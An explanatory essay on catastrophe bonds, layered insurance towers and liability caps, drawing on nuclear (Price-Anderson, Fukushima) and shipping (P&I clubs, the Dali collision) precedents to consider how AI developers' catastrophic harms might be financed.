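# Catastrophe bonds and layered capital for AI harms larger than one firm can pay for

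## How a loss too large for one firm is divided into layers

A catastrophe bond is a loan whose lenders lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, so that the money can pay for the damage. Insurers have sold such bonds since the 1990s, mostly against hurricanes and earthquakes. A bond normally covers one slice of a possible loss, while the insurer's own funds, other insurers or a government cover the rest. Each slice is called a layer, and all the layers together are called a coverage tower.

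The same idea now appears in proposals about artificial intelligence, because a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) could do more damage than it can pay for. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that covering harms such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an AI system will take purpose-built institutions. These might include a mutual (an insurer owned by the firms it insures), catastrophe bonds and a government backstop.

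### What limited liability leaves unpaid

A company pays damages out of what it owns, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. So a firm worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm pays at most $10 billion, and its victims bear the other $90 billion. The firm would probably pay even less, because much of a technology company's value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster would reduce long before a court reached a verdict.

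Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a firm behaves. Let x be the cost of the care the firm takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm from an accident, and y the firm's assets. The socially optimal x minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that considers only its own money minimizes x + p(x)·min(y, h), because it cannot lose more than y in an accident.

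Suppose $200 million of extra testing would cut the chance of the $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $100 million (1% of $10 billion), so the firm would skip it.

The same arithmetic distorts a firm's decision about whether to enter a business. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses just because it can't lose more than its assets. The firm also has less reason to insure, since nine-tenths of the premium for $100 billion of cover would go toward harm it would never have had to pay for. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it owes damages however careful it was.

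Shavell's model implies that a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has little reason to pay for the upper layers of a tower unless someone requires it to. There is evidence that firms behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found a strong judgment-proof effect, and one in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the answer, but the implication of Shavell's model doesn't depend on Trout's evidence.

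### The arithmetic of a tower

Two numbers define a layer. The attachment point, a, is the size of loss at which the layer starts to pay, and the limit, l, is the most it will pay. For a loss L, the layer pays

min(max(L − a, 0), l).

A layer pays the amount by which the loss exceeds its attachment point, up to the layer's limit. If the loss is below the attachment point, the layer pays nothing.

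In a hypothetical tower, the firm bears the first $1 billion of a loss (its retention), an industry pool pays the next $4 billion, catastrophe bonds pay the next $1 billion, and the state pays everything above $6 billion.

| Loss | Firm | Industry pool | Bonds | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $44 billion |

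Bondholders lose half their money in a $5.5 billion loss. They lose all of it in a $50 billion loss, but that covers little of the total, and the state pays 88%. Doubling the bond layer would reduce the state's share only to 86%.

Several payers can also share a layer. In an example from the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022), a hypothetical coastal home insurer wants $200 million of cover for losses above $800 million. A catastrophe bond supplies 60% of that cover, and ordinary reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, supplies the rest.

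The layers are ordered by how frequent and severe the losses are. *Hurricane Beryl*, Meenan's study of how Jamaica pays for storms, explains that savings and credit lines suit frequent, smaller losses. Insurance and bonds tend to cost more per dollar of cover, so governments keep them for rare, severe losses.

### When the money comes in

What most separates the layers is the moment at which somebody has to hand over the cash.

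A firm can post collateral by setting aside cash or safe assets before anything goes wrong, so victims need not chase a bankrupt company. But the firm cannot use that money for anything else, and a high requirement shuts out firms that ought to operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that in his model the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. When the requirement is close to the full harm, lowering it slightly lets in some parties whose activity is worth its risks, and letting in the others does almost no damage.

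The members of an industry pool can instead promise to pay after a loss, an arrangement known as retrospective assessment. They can keep using the money in their businesses until the pool needs it, but the pool can collect only what they are able to pay at that point. If four firms owe $1 billion each and one fails, either the pool is $1 billion short or the other three owe a third more. An AI pool would face this risk because a disaster at one developer could reduce the value of all of them, and there are few developers to share the loss. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

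With a catastrophe bond, investors lend the money at the start and a trust holds it, so the cash is already there if a disaster happens. But the cover lasts only a few years and usually pays out once. After a payout, the layer stays empty until investors agree to fund it again, at whatever price they then ask.

The state raises its share last, through taxes or borrowing. A government can often raise $44 billion, which no private layer in the example could, but it may delay, argue, or pay less than people expected. If it charges nothing for the promise, the public carries a risk from which the firm profits, although the state can recover some of the money from the industry afterwards (recoupment). Trout lists "charity hazard" among the things that weaken a firm's caution, because the prospect of a bailout, even one not promised in writing, caps what the firm stands to lose.

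### How a catastrophe bond works

The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) describes one bond from its sale to its total loss. American Family Mutual, a US insurer, sponsored the bond to protect itself against a bad year of thunderstorms and tornadoes. In November 2010 it arranged the deal through a special purpose vehicle called Mariah Re, a separate company between the insurer and the investors.

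Investors paid Mariah Re $100 million for three-year bonds. Mariah Re put the cash in a fund of US Treasury securities, so the bond was fully collateralized, meaning that safe assets covered the whole limit from the first day. American Family paid Mariah Re $6.25 million a year, which Mariah Re passed on to the investors, together with the fund's interest, as the bond's coupon. If no qualifying loss had occurred in the three years, the investors would have got their $100 million back.

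The trigger was the whole insurance industry's storm losses across the United States, as estimated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. If they passed $825 million, American Family would receive a dollar for every further dollar of loss, up to $100 million. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, AIR's estimate stood at $836.6 million by the end of October, which by the layer formula cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later AIR changed its classification of one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, past the top of the layer, so the investors lost the full $100 million, $88.4 million more than under the October estimate.

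If the sponsor fails, the money in the vehicle should still be protected, because the vehicle is what Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) calls "bankruptcy remote". The collateral must also be safe. Before 2008, investment banks often guaranteed it, and Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four bonds when it collapsed in September 2008. According to the Chicago Fed, no new bonds were sold from then until January 2009, and Treasury funds then became the usual collateral.

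An AI company could not simply copy American Family, which is an insurer. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* reports that about 85% of world capacity in insurance-linked securities (catastrophe bonds and similar investments) falls under Bermuda's rules. Those rules let the vehicles that issue the securities sell only reinsurance, so companies that are not insurers have to go through an intermediary. In January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of vehicle that could deal with large companies directly.

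### Triggers and basis risk

Mariah Re had an index trigger, which depends on industry-wide losses. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, and a parametric trigger depends on a physical or technical measurement such as wind speed. Some bonds instead use a computer model's estimate of the loss.

The choice of trigger is mostly between accuracy and speed. An indemnity trigger matches the sponsor's loss closely, but investors have to understand the sponsor's business and everyone has to wait for the claims. The Chicago Fed found that bonds with indemnity triggers took two to three years to pay on average, compared with three months for index and parametric ones. The quicker triggers carry basis risk, which means the bond may fail to pay when there is a loss, or pay when there is none.

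In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond on Jamaica's behalf, with a trigger that depended on a storm's path and central air pressure. Hurricane Beryl passed south of the island that July, and the bond paid nothing. If the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north, Meenan calculates, Jamaica would have received at least $45 million. Critics quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) argued that such rigid conditions protect investors and leave the country exposed. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and the calculation agent confirmed a full payout nine days after landfall.

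Meenan thinks Beryl was not a case of basis risk, because the bond was meant for losses that come about once in 42 years, while Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the economy, and Jamaica had other funds for it. Meenan concedes that 25 years is a short record, but the argument seems right. A layer that attaches high up is not supposed to pay for a middling loss, however good its trigger. Still, it is hard to name a measure for AI accidents that, like air pressure for storms, everyone accepts and that tracks damage tolerably well.

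### Expected loss and the multiple

Investors compare bonds by their expected loss, the average share of the limit that they lose in a year. A $100 million bond with a 1% yearly chance of total loss and a further 1% chance of losing half has an expected loss of 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%, or $1.5 million a year. If investors want 6% a year above the safe rate, the multiple is 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4. The sponsor then pays $6 million a year for cover with an average payout of $1.5 million a year.

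For a layer that follows the payout formula, the expected loss is the average, over every point t in the layer, of the chance that the loss exceeds t:

(1/l) ∫ P(L > t) dt, taken from a to a + l.

A layer's expected loss, as a share of its size, lies between the chance that the layer pays anything and the chance that it pays in full. For Jamaica's current $200 million bond, the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts those two chances at 3.86% and 1.08% a year and the expected loss at 2.48%. Investors receive a risk margin of 6.75%, about 2.7 times the expected loss.

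The 2024 bond had an expected loss of 1.5% and a margin of 7%, according to the trade publication Artemis, for a multiple of about 4.7. The World Bank had changed risk modellers since the bond two years earlier, so cover did not necessarily become as much cheaper as the change in the multiple implies. Expected loss is always an estimate. Much of what investors charge is for doubt about that estimate, and they charge more if the loss might come when their other investments are doing badly.

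### Three aims for one stack

People who propose a tower for AI may want it to compensate victims, make the firm take care, or make the firm's safety promises costly to break. A design that serves one of these goals can be useless or harmful for another.

Victims need enough money reasonably soon, and a public fund would provide it as well as a bond. A catastrophe bond pays its sponsor, so if the sponsor is a developer going bankrupt, the contract has to direct the money to the injured, or other creditors may get to it first.

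A firm's care depends on how much it stands to lose, so a tower can make it less careful. Without a tower, the $10 billion firm risks all $10 billion. With the tower above and a law that frees it from liability beyond its retention, it risks $1 billion. Its victims are far better off, but the firm has only a tenth of its former reason to be careful. The remedy for this moral hazard is to make the price of coverage depend on the firm's conduct. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion and could observe the extra testing would cut the yearly premium by about $1 billion, so the firm would benefit from spending $200 million on the testing. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe it, and to no care if they cannot. Bonds give sponsors less incentive to be careful because their payments are largely fixed for three or four years,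 and a sponsor that grows careless may pay no more until it needs a new bond.

A developer's promises can be backed separately, by a deposit that the firm forfeits on breach. Suppose the firm promises not to release a model until outsiders have tested it. Breaking that promise may cause no immediate harm, so liability law may never apply, but a deposit can still deter the breach. If breaking the promise is worth B to the firm and the chance of detection and forfeit is q, a deposit D deters when qD > B. With a gain of $300 million and a 50% chance of detection and forfeit, the deposit has to exceed $600 million. That sum would cover little of a $50 billion loss, but it could be enough to make the firm keep its promise. The deposit has to be the firm's own money, because if the firm sponsored a catastrophe bond with the breach as its trigger, the investors would lose their principal and the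 firm would collect it.

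## Nuclear power: insurance, industry assessments and a cap on liability

The United States has had layered coverage for nuclear accidents since 1957. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but insurers together could offer only $60 million of liability cover. Utilities and equipment makers testified that they would stay out of a business in which one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act therefore capped liability for an accident at $560 million, with insurers paying the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues recount in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a draft of the nuclear regulator's report to Congress.

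That federal layer ended for large reactors in 1982. The other reactor operators now provide this coverage instead of the government, and nobody has promised to pay for losses above it.

### The site policy and the industry assessment

Every site with a large reactor (100 megawatts or more) must carry $500 million of liability insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the limit. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies. Its document *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so a large claim would use up the cover unless the insurers agreed to restore it.

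If an accident costs more than $500 million, retrospective assessments pay the excess. Every operator of a large reactor owes an equal share for each reactor it runs, whoever caused the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) caps the assessment at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 of that due in any one year. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, operators can owe a surcharge of up to 5%. The Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool: 94 in operation and one closed unit at San Onofre in California.

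| Source of money | Per reactor | Total for 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | – | $0.50 billion |
| Industry assessment | $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| 5% surcharge | $7.901 million | $0.75 billion |
| All together | | $16.26 billion |

The total depends on the number of reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 under routine oversight, because Palisades in Michigan returned to operation in 2025. If Palisades has joined the pool, the total is about $16.4 billion. The caps also rise with inflation at least once every five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current caps.

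The full assessment would take more than six years to collect, with each of 95 reactors contributing $24.714 million a year, or about $2.35 billion in total. Congress chose instalments to protect the operators' finances. Arceneaux and colleagues tested what a sample of operators could afford and arrived at a maximum yearly assessment of between $20 million and $50 million, which leaves little room to collect the money faster. A company with 20 reactors would already owe $494 million a year.

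The government can lend money to cover a shortfall until assessments are collected. *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, requires the Commission to ask Congress to advance the missing money or, where Congress has approved it, to borrow from the Treasury. Later assessments repay the advance with interest, so the operators still bear the loss in this part of the tower.

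Operators must prove every year that they could pay an assessment. They can do this with a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that the cash would be available within three months. If an operator defaults, the Commission may pay on its behalf and acquires a lien on everything the operator owns. If the operator could reimburse the Commission but fails to do so within 120 days of being told to, it faces a 30-day suspension of its licence and possibly revocation.

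Losing the licence is a serious threat to a company whose plant earns money only while it runs. The threat would be less effective after an accident that led regulators to shut similar reactors everywhere, because the lien would attach to idle plants.

### What lies above the industry layer

Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). People often leave this out and say that the government pays whatever the two layers do not. Even the report first describes the Commission as protecting operators against awards above the limit.

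The statute supports the second description. For a large reactor, it caps total liability for an accident at the insurance and assessments the law requires, plus the surcharge. Above that cap, victims have no claim against the operator, the reactor's manufacturer or anyone else the Act protects. Congress promises that it "will thoroughly review" the accident and do whatever it decides is necessary to provide full and prompt compensation.

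Once a court determines that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, a list of possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate can debate a resolution approving the plan for no more than ten hours. Senators may vote it down, and the statute has no provision for the victims if they do. Congress also kept the right to raise the money through a levy on reactor operators, so the industry could end up paying more than the cap.

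The court must approve payments above 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, normally under a plan that sets priorities among claimants and reserves money for illnesses that appear years later. Victims could not claim on their own policies, because all US property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

The original federal layer shrank as private money replaced it. Amendments in 1965 reduced the government's share by a dollar for every extra dollar of private insurance, and in 1975 Congress added the industry assessment, initially capped at $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the Commission licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty assessments of $5 million, plus $160 million of site insurance, came to $560 million, and the government's share fell to zero. Arceneaux and colleagues state that Congress's remaining role is neither an indemnity nor a guarantee.

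Anyone who cites Price-Anderson as a model for a state layer above AI developers has to specify which part they mean. The 1957 version had a state layer of $500 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have one: their operators carry at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays the rest, up to $560 million in total. The government also indemnifies the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites for their entire liability, which the law caps at $16.6 billion. Large commercial reactors have no such layer, only a cap and a political commitment, which give victims considerably weaker protection.

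The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Residents near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas had sued, together with an environmental group and a labour union. A federal district court had ruled the cap unconstitutional, reasoning that it took away the plaintiffs' right to full damages and encouraged carelessness.

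The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices held that Congress could rationally limit liability to get a nuclear industry built, and that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit. Victims would have an assured fund, easier proof in a serious accident and Congress's commitment to act, whereas a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might yield very little. The Court was thus using the judgment-proof problem as an argument for a cap. Its ruling allowed Congress to limit liability in this way but did not oblige it to pay anything above the limit.

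### What the tower has paid

Reactor owners have never had to pay the industry assessment. The largest test of the layered coverage was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when $140 million of site insurance was in place. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

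The total cost was about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. For the 243 incidents reported from 1957 to 2018, the insurers paid a total of about $522 million, not much more than today's limit for a single site.

This is a good record for small accidents, but it doesn't show whether 95 assessments would arrive on time or whether Congress would act if losses exceeded the cap. Three Mile Island also showed that the public may bear only a small part of a nuclear loss. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The owner had only $300 million of property insurance.

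### The operators' own mutual

After that experience the Commission began to require each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, enough to stabilize and decontaminate the reactor after an accident. US operators can now buy this cover only from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual they set up in 1980. NEIL also covers part of the cost of long outages.

A bad accident at one plant costs all of NEIL's members money. Utilities disclose in their annual reports that NEIL can charge them roughly ten times their annual premium if its losses exceed its reserves. In years with few losses, it returns surplus to its members. Its own engineers inspect plants and set standards for areas such as fire protection.

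NEIL also relies on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from rival utilities spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reads them out to the assembled chief executives, which embarrasses those with the worst grades. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. An operator that lets its standards slip can therefore expect to pay more for insurance before any accident, which is the kind of pricing that Shavell's model requires.

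It is less clear how much the insurance contributes to safety. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years, and its management had largely ignored the criticism. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the utility's board that its executives were to blame, and the chairman and the president both left. INPO's criticism had little effect until a regulator with the power to close the plant acted.

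US reactors have become far more reliable since 1980, with fewer emergency shutdowns and much more time in operation. But the Commission tightened its rules over the same years, and competitive electricity markets began to reward plants for running, so the improvement cannot be credited to the mutual alone.

### Fukushima: unlimited liability and a fund built afterwards

Japan, by contrast, holds nuclear operators liable without limit but requires them to have only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Germany also has unlimited liability and requires 2.5 billion euros of security, several times as much.

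In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Private insurers had excluded earthquakes, so the 120 billion yen came from the state, under an indemnity contract for which TEPCO had paid a fee. That payment covered about 1.3% of what compensation alone is now expected to cost. TEPCO owed the rest but did not have the money. Bankruptcy would have made things worse for the victims, because Japanese law put TEPCO's bondholders ahead of them.

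Within six months the Japanese parliament had created a fund to keep TEPCO solvent. The state gives the fund special bonds. The fund cashes them in as needed and passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. The fund repays the state out of yearly contributions from all of Japan's nuclear operators, plus an extra contribution from TEPCO in years when it can afford one. The regular contributions began at 163 billion yen a year, about two-thirds of it from companies that had nothing to do with the accident. In 2012 the fund also bought 1 trillion yen of TEPCO shares and took control of the company.

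This amounts to an industry assessment that Japan set up after the loss, when the utilities were poorly placed to pay it. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, and several of the contributing utilities were losing money. They could spread the cost over decades only because the state had advanced the cash.

In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the total cost to 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion at the time.

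| Cost | Estimate | Who is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 trillion yen | TEPCO, other nuclear operators and electricity customers |
| Decontamination | 4.0 trillion yen | The state, which hopes to recover it by selling TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 trillion yen | The state's energy budget |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 trillion yen | TEPCO |

Customers began paying in 2020, when the government added a charge to electricity grid fees to collect 2.4 trillion yen over 40 years. Households that buy power from companies without reactors pay it too. The state also pays the interest on the money it has advanced.

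American sources give other totals. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues put all damages above $200 billion. Both figures far exceed the $16.3 billion in the American tower. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a full assessment for each damaged reactor. But the cap applies per incident, so that figure is right only if the three releases count as three incidents. If a court treated them as one, operators would owe over $30 billion less.

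Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi site, but the company did not build defences against one. One case isn't enough to show how liability affects care, but this one fits Shavell's model of a judgment-proof firm.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act think its cap on liability is a subsidy. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) calls it a "major legacy subsidy" that underlies all civilian nuclear power in the country. Operators do not have to insure against damage above the cap, so the price of their electricity leaves out the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing in more than 60 years and gives victims money that a lawsuit might not. The first reply is weak because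 free insurance against a rare disaster is worth something to whoever receives it, even if the disaster has not happened.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated that the cap on liability subsidizes each reactor by about $22 million a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

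A rough calculation shows why the estimates differ so much. Arceneaux and colleagues report a 5% chance of a core-damage accident over ten years. If that refers to the whole US fleet, it is about one chance in 19,000 per reactor per year. The costliest accident in the plant studies they collected would do $56.8 billion of off-site damage, $40.5 billion more than the tower holds. If every core-damage accident were that bad, the uncovered loss would average about $2.2 million a year for each reactor. If only one in ten were that bad, the average would be about $215,000. If that one in ten cost $200 billion, as Fukushima did on the higher American estimate, the average would be nearly $1 million. The result depends mostly on how often a meltdown leads to a very large release, and there have been too few meltdowns to tell. All of these sums are small compared with the several hundred million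 dollars of electricity that a big reactor sells in a year.

A small subsidy could still make operators less careful, but so could the way the industry shares losses. Suppose a company with one reactor causes a $10 billion accident. Its insurers pay the first $500 million, and it owes about $100 million of the rest, the same as a company with one well-run reactor on the other side of the country. For losses up to $16.3 billion, this sharing weakens the operator's incentive to be careful. The cap matters only above that point, where it protects whatever the operator has left.

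In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a liability cap makes utilities careless, because licensing rules remain just as strict and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss. Three Mile Island supports the second point, since the owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a cleanup bill far larger than the public's claims. An AI developer might lose much less, because its model would still exist after causing a disaster. Even for reactors the argument is incomplete, because NEIL now insures the plant and so covers part of the utility's loss. Operators stay careful largely because the Commission, INPO and NEIL inspect them and because they could lose their licence.

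In 2024 Congress extended the Act for 40 years, to the end of 2065. Arceneaux and colleagues' draft recommended ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the Act as old reactors closed and new designs arrived. The total coverage may shrink before 2065. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996, and each one that leaves the pool reduces the coverage by up to $166 million. Some of the small reactors that companies now hope to build would not make up the difference, because those below 100 megawatts owe no assessment.

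## Shipping: mutual clubs that call on members after a loss

Since the nineteenth century, shipowners have shared large liabilities through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. These are mutuals that cover what a shipowner owes to others, including injured crew, passengers, cargo owners, harbours, and governments that have to remove a wreck. Owners insure the ship itself separately. Members fund the clubs partly through payments due after an accident, like the reactor operators' assessments. The twelve largest clubs form the International Group of P&I Clubs, which covers around 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim*.

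### How a club collects its money

Each year, a member pays an advance call, which works like an ordinary premium. If claims are worse than expected, the club can charge a supplementary call, usually a percentage of the advance call. An owner who paid $400,000 in advance would owe another $80,000 under a 20% supplementary call.

Liability claims can take years to settle, and the club keeps each policy year open in the meantime. An owner who leaves must therefore pay a release call to be freed from any later supplementary calls. West P&I's *No 11 2024/25 Class 1 (P&I) and Class 2 (FD&D)* set this at 15% of the total call the club expected for the year, or $60,000 for the owner above. Without such a charge, members could avoid supplementary calls by leaving as soon as a bad year became apparent. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) points out that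 the clubs make no profit, so the other members must cover whatever one member fails to pay.

Clubs try to avoid supplementary calls. Skuld (2025), a Norwegian club, budgeted for none in any year from 2022/23 to 2026/27. The clubs can afford this because they together hold about $6.8 billion in free reserves, according to the broker Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). In 2025/26 they lost about $250 million on insurance but earned $1.1 billion on their investments. In normal years, a club works much like any well-funded insurer and saves supplementary calls for emergencies.

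### The tower for 2026/27

No single club could pay for the worst accidents, so the Group stacks several layers above each club's own funds.

| Layer | Starts at | Ends at | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club retention | 0 | $10 million | The club that insures the ship |
| Pool | $10 million | $100 million | All twelve clubs |
| Main reinsurance | $100 million | $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
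| Overspill reinsurance | $2.35 billion | $3.35 billion | Outside reinsurers |
| Overspill call | $3.35 billion | About $8 billion | Shipowner members of every club |

The clubs also insure themselves through Hydra, a captive insurer that the Group owns in Bermuda. Hydra covers part of the pool and bears roughly the first $104 million a year of losses in the lowest part of the main reinsurance.

Shipowners pay for the reinsurance by ship type and size. The UK P&I Club (2025) lists rates of $1.0237 per gross ton for container ships, 15% more than the year before, and $0.5751 for dry cargo ships. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons pays about $102,000 a year. The Group raised the container rate because of recent losses, so careful owners of container ships help pay for other owners' accidents.

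Some claims have lower ceilings, such as $1 billion for oil pollution and $2 billion for passengers. The reinsurers will normally pay for any number of accidents in a year, each up to the full limit. For malicious cyberattacks, they do this only up to $750 million per claim, and above that they will pay no more than $1.6 billion in the whole year. They set this annual cap because one piece of malicious software could disable many ships at once. The clubs have agreed to share any resulting shortfall, so shipowners bear the remaining risk.

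### What an overspill call could raise

An overspill claim is the part of a claim that exceeds the main reinsurance. The Group has bought cover for the first $1 billion of it. Beyond that, the clubs can charge all their shipowner members an overspill call, whoever caused the accident.

Until February 1996, there was no limit on what members could owe. Gard's *VI Rules on Overspill Claims and Overspill Calls and related matters* now set a maximum for each ship based on its tonnage. For any one overspill claim, a club can call for at most 2.5% of the ship's limit for property damage under a 1976 convention on shipowners' liability. That limit is 167,000 Special Drawing Rights (a basket of currencies defined by the International Monetary Fund) for the first 500 tons, plus 167 for each additional ton up to 30,000, then 125 for each ton up to 70,000, and 83 for each ton above that.

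The convention's figure for a 100,000-ton ship is 12.58 million units, and 2.5% of that is about 315,000. If a unit is worth $1.40, the owner would owe at most $440,000, a little more than four years of the reinsurance charge for a container ship of that size. The owner of a 10,000-ton ship would owe at most about $61,000.

Estimates of the total vary with the size of the fleet and the exchange rate, and only some seem to include the lower layers. The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls* (2021) put the calls alone at about $6.3 billion. The broker Marsh's *An eye on P&I* (2025) gives a theoretical cap of $8.9 billion, and Skuld gives an overall limit of about $8 billion for 2026/27. If Skuld's figure covers all the layers, members would have to supply up to about $4.7 billion above the reinsurance.

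The full total is also available only if every owner pays. Under Gard's rules, a club has to pay an overspill claim only as its members' money comes in, and it can deduct whatever it cannot collect at reasonable cost. Owners who have paid their maximum do not have to make up for those who default. The shortfall falls on the shipowner who caused the accident, and on the victims if that owner cannot pay. An expert panel settles any dispute about whether the club tried hard enough to collect, and its decision cannot be appealed.

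The clubs have never made an overspill call, so nobody knows how much of the theoretical sum would arrive, or how soon.

### The Dali and the Key Bridge

They came closest after the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers, and the main shipping channel stayed blocked until June. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire. Grace Ocean owned the Dali and Synergy Marine operated it. Both were Singapore companies, and their liability insurer was the Britannia P&I Club.

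The two companies asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million under an 1851 law. The law caps what a shipowner owes at the value of the ship after the accident, unless the owner knew or should have known of the fault that caused it. The companies settled the largest claims before the court could rule on whether the limit applied to them.

The federal government had asked for $103.1 million, mainly for clearing the channel, and settled for $102 million in October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. ACE American, which had insured the bridge and paid Maryland $350 million, recovered that amount from the ship's owner and operator. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026, about 51 times the cap the companies had sought. The families of the dead workers settled later that month, and the judge postponed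 the trial on 1 June (AP, 2026).

Most of the 54 original claimants had settled or withdrawn by August 2026, when the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses. The ruling followed a 1927 Supreme Court decision that lets people recover such losses only if the accident damaged their own property (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). The judge dismissed claims from dockworkers, exporters and a sugar company, among others. The city of Baltimore can still sue over a water main, and four cargo claims also remain.

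The city argues that a criminal conviction would prevent the companies from using the 1851 law, and a judge has scheduled a criminal trial for October 2027. Maryland also plans to sue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. The state would keep the first $50 million it recovers and split the rest equally with Grace Ocean and Synergy, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

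The clubs now expect the accident to cost at least $2.8 billion. The tower in force in March 2024 was slightly smaller than today's, with $2 billion of main reinsurance and $1 billion of overspill reinsurance. It divides the loss as follows.

| Layer | Limit in 2024/25 | Share of a $2.8 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Britannia's retention | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pool | $90 million | $90 million |
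| Main reinsurance | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Overspill reinsurance | $1 billion | $700 million |
| Overspill call | Several billion dollars | 0 |

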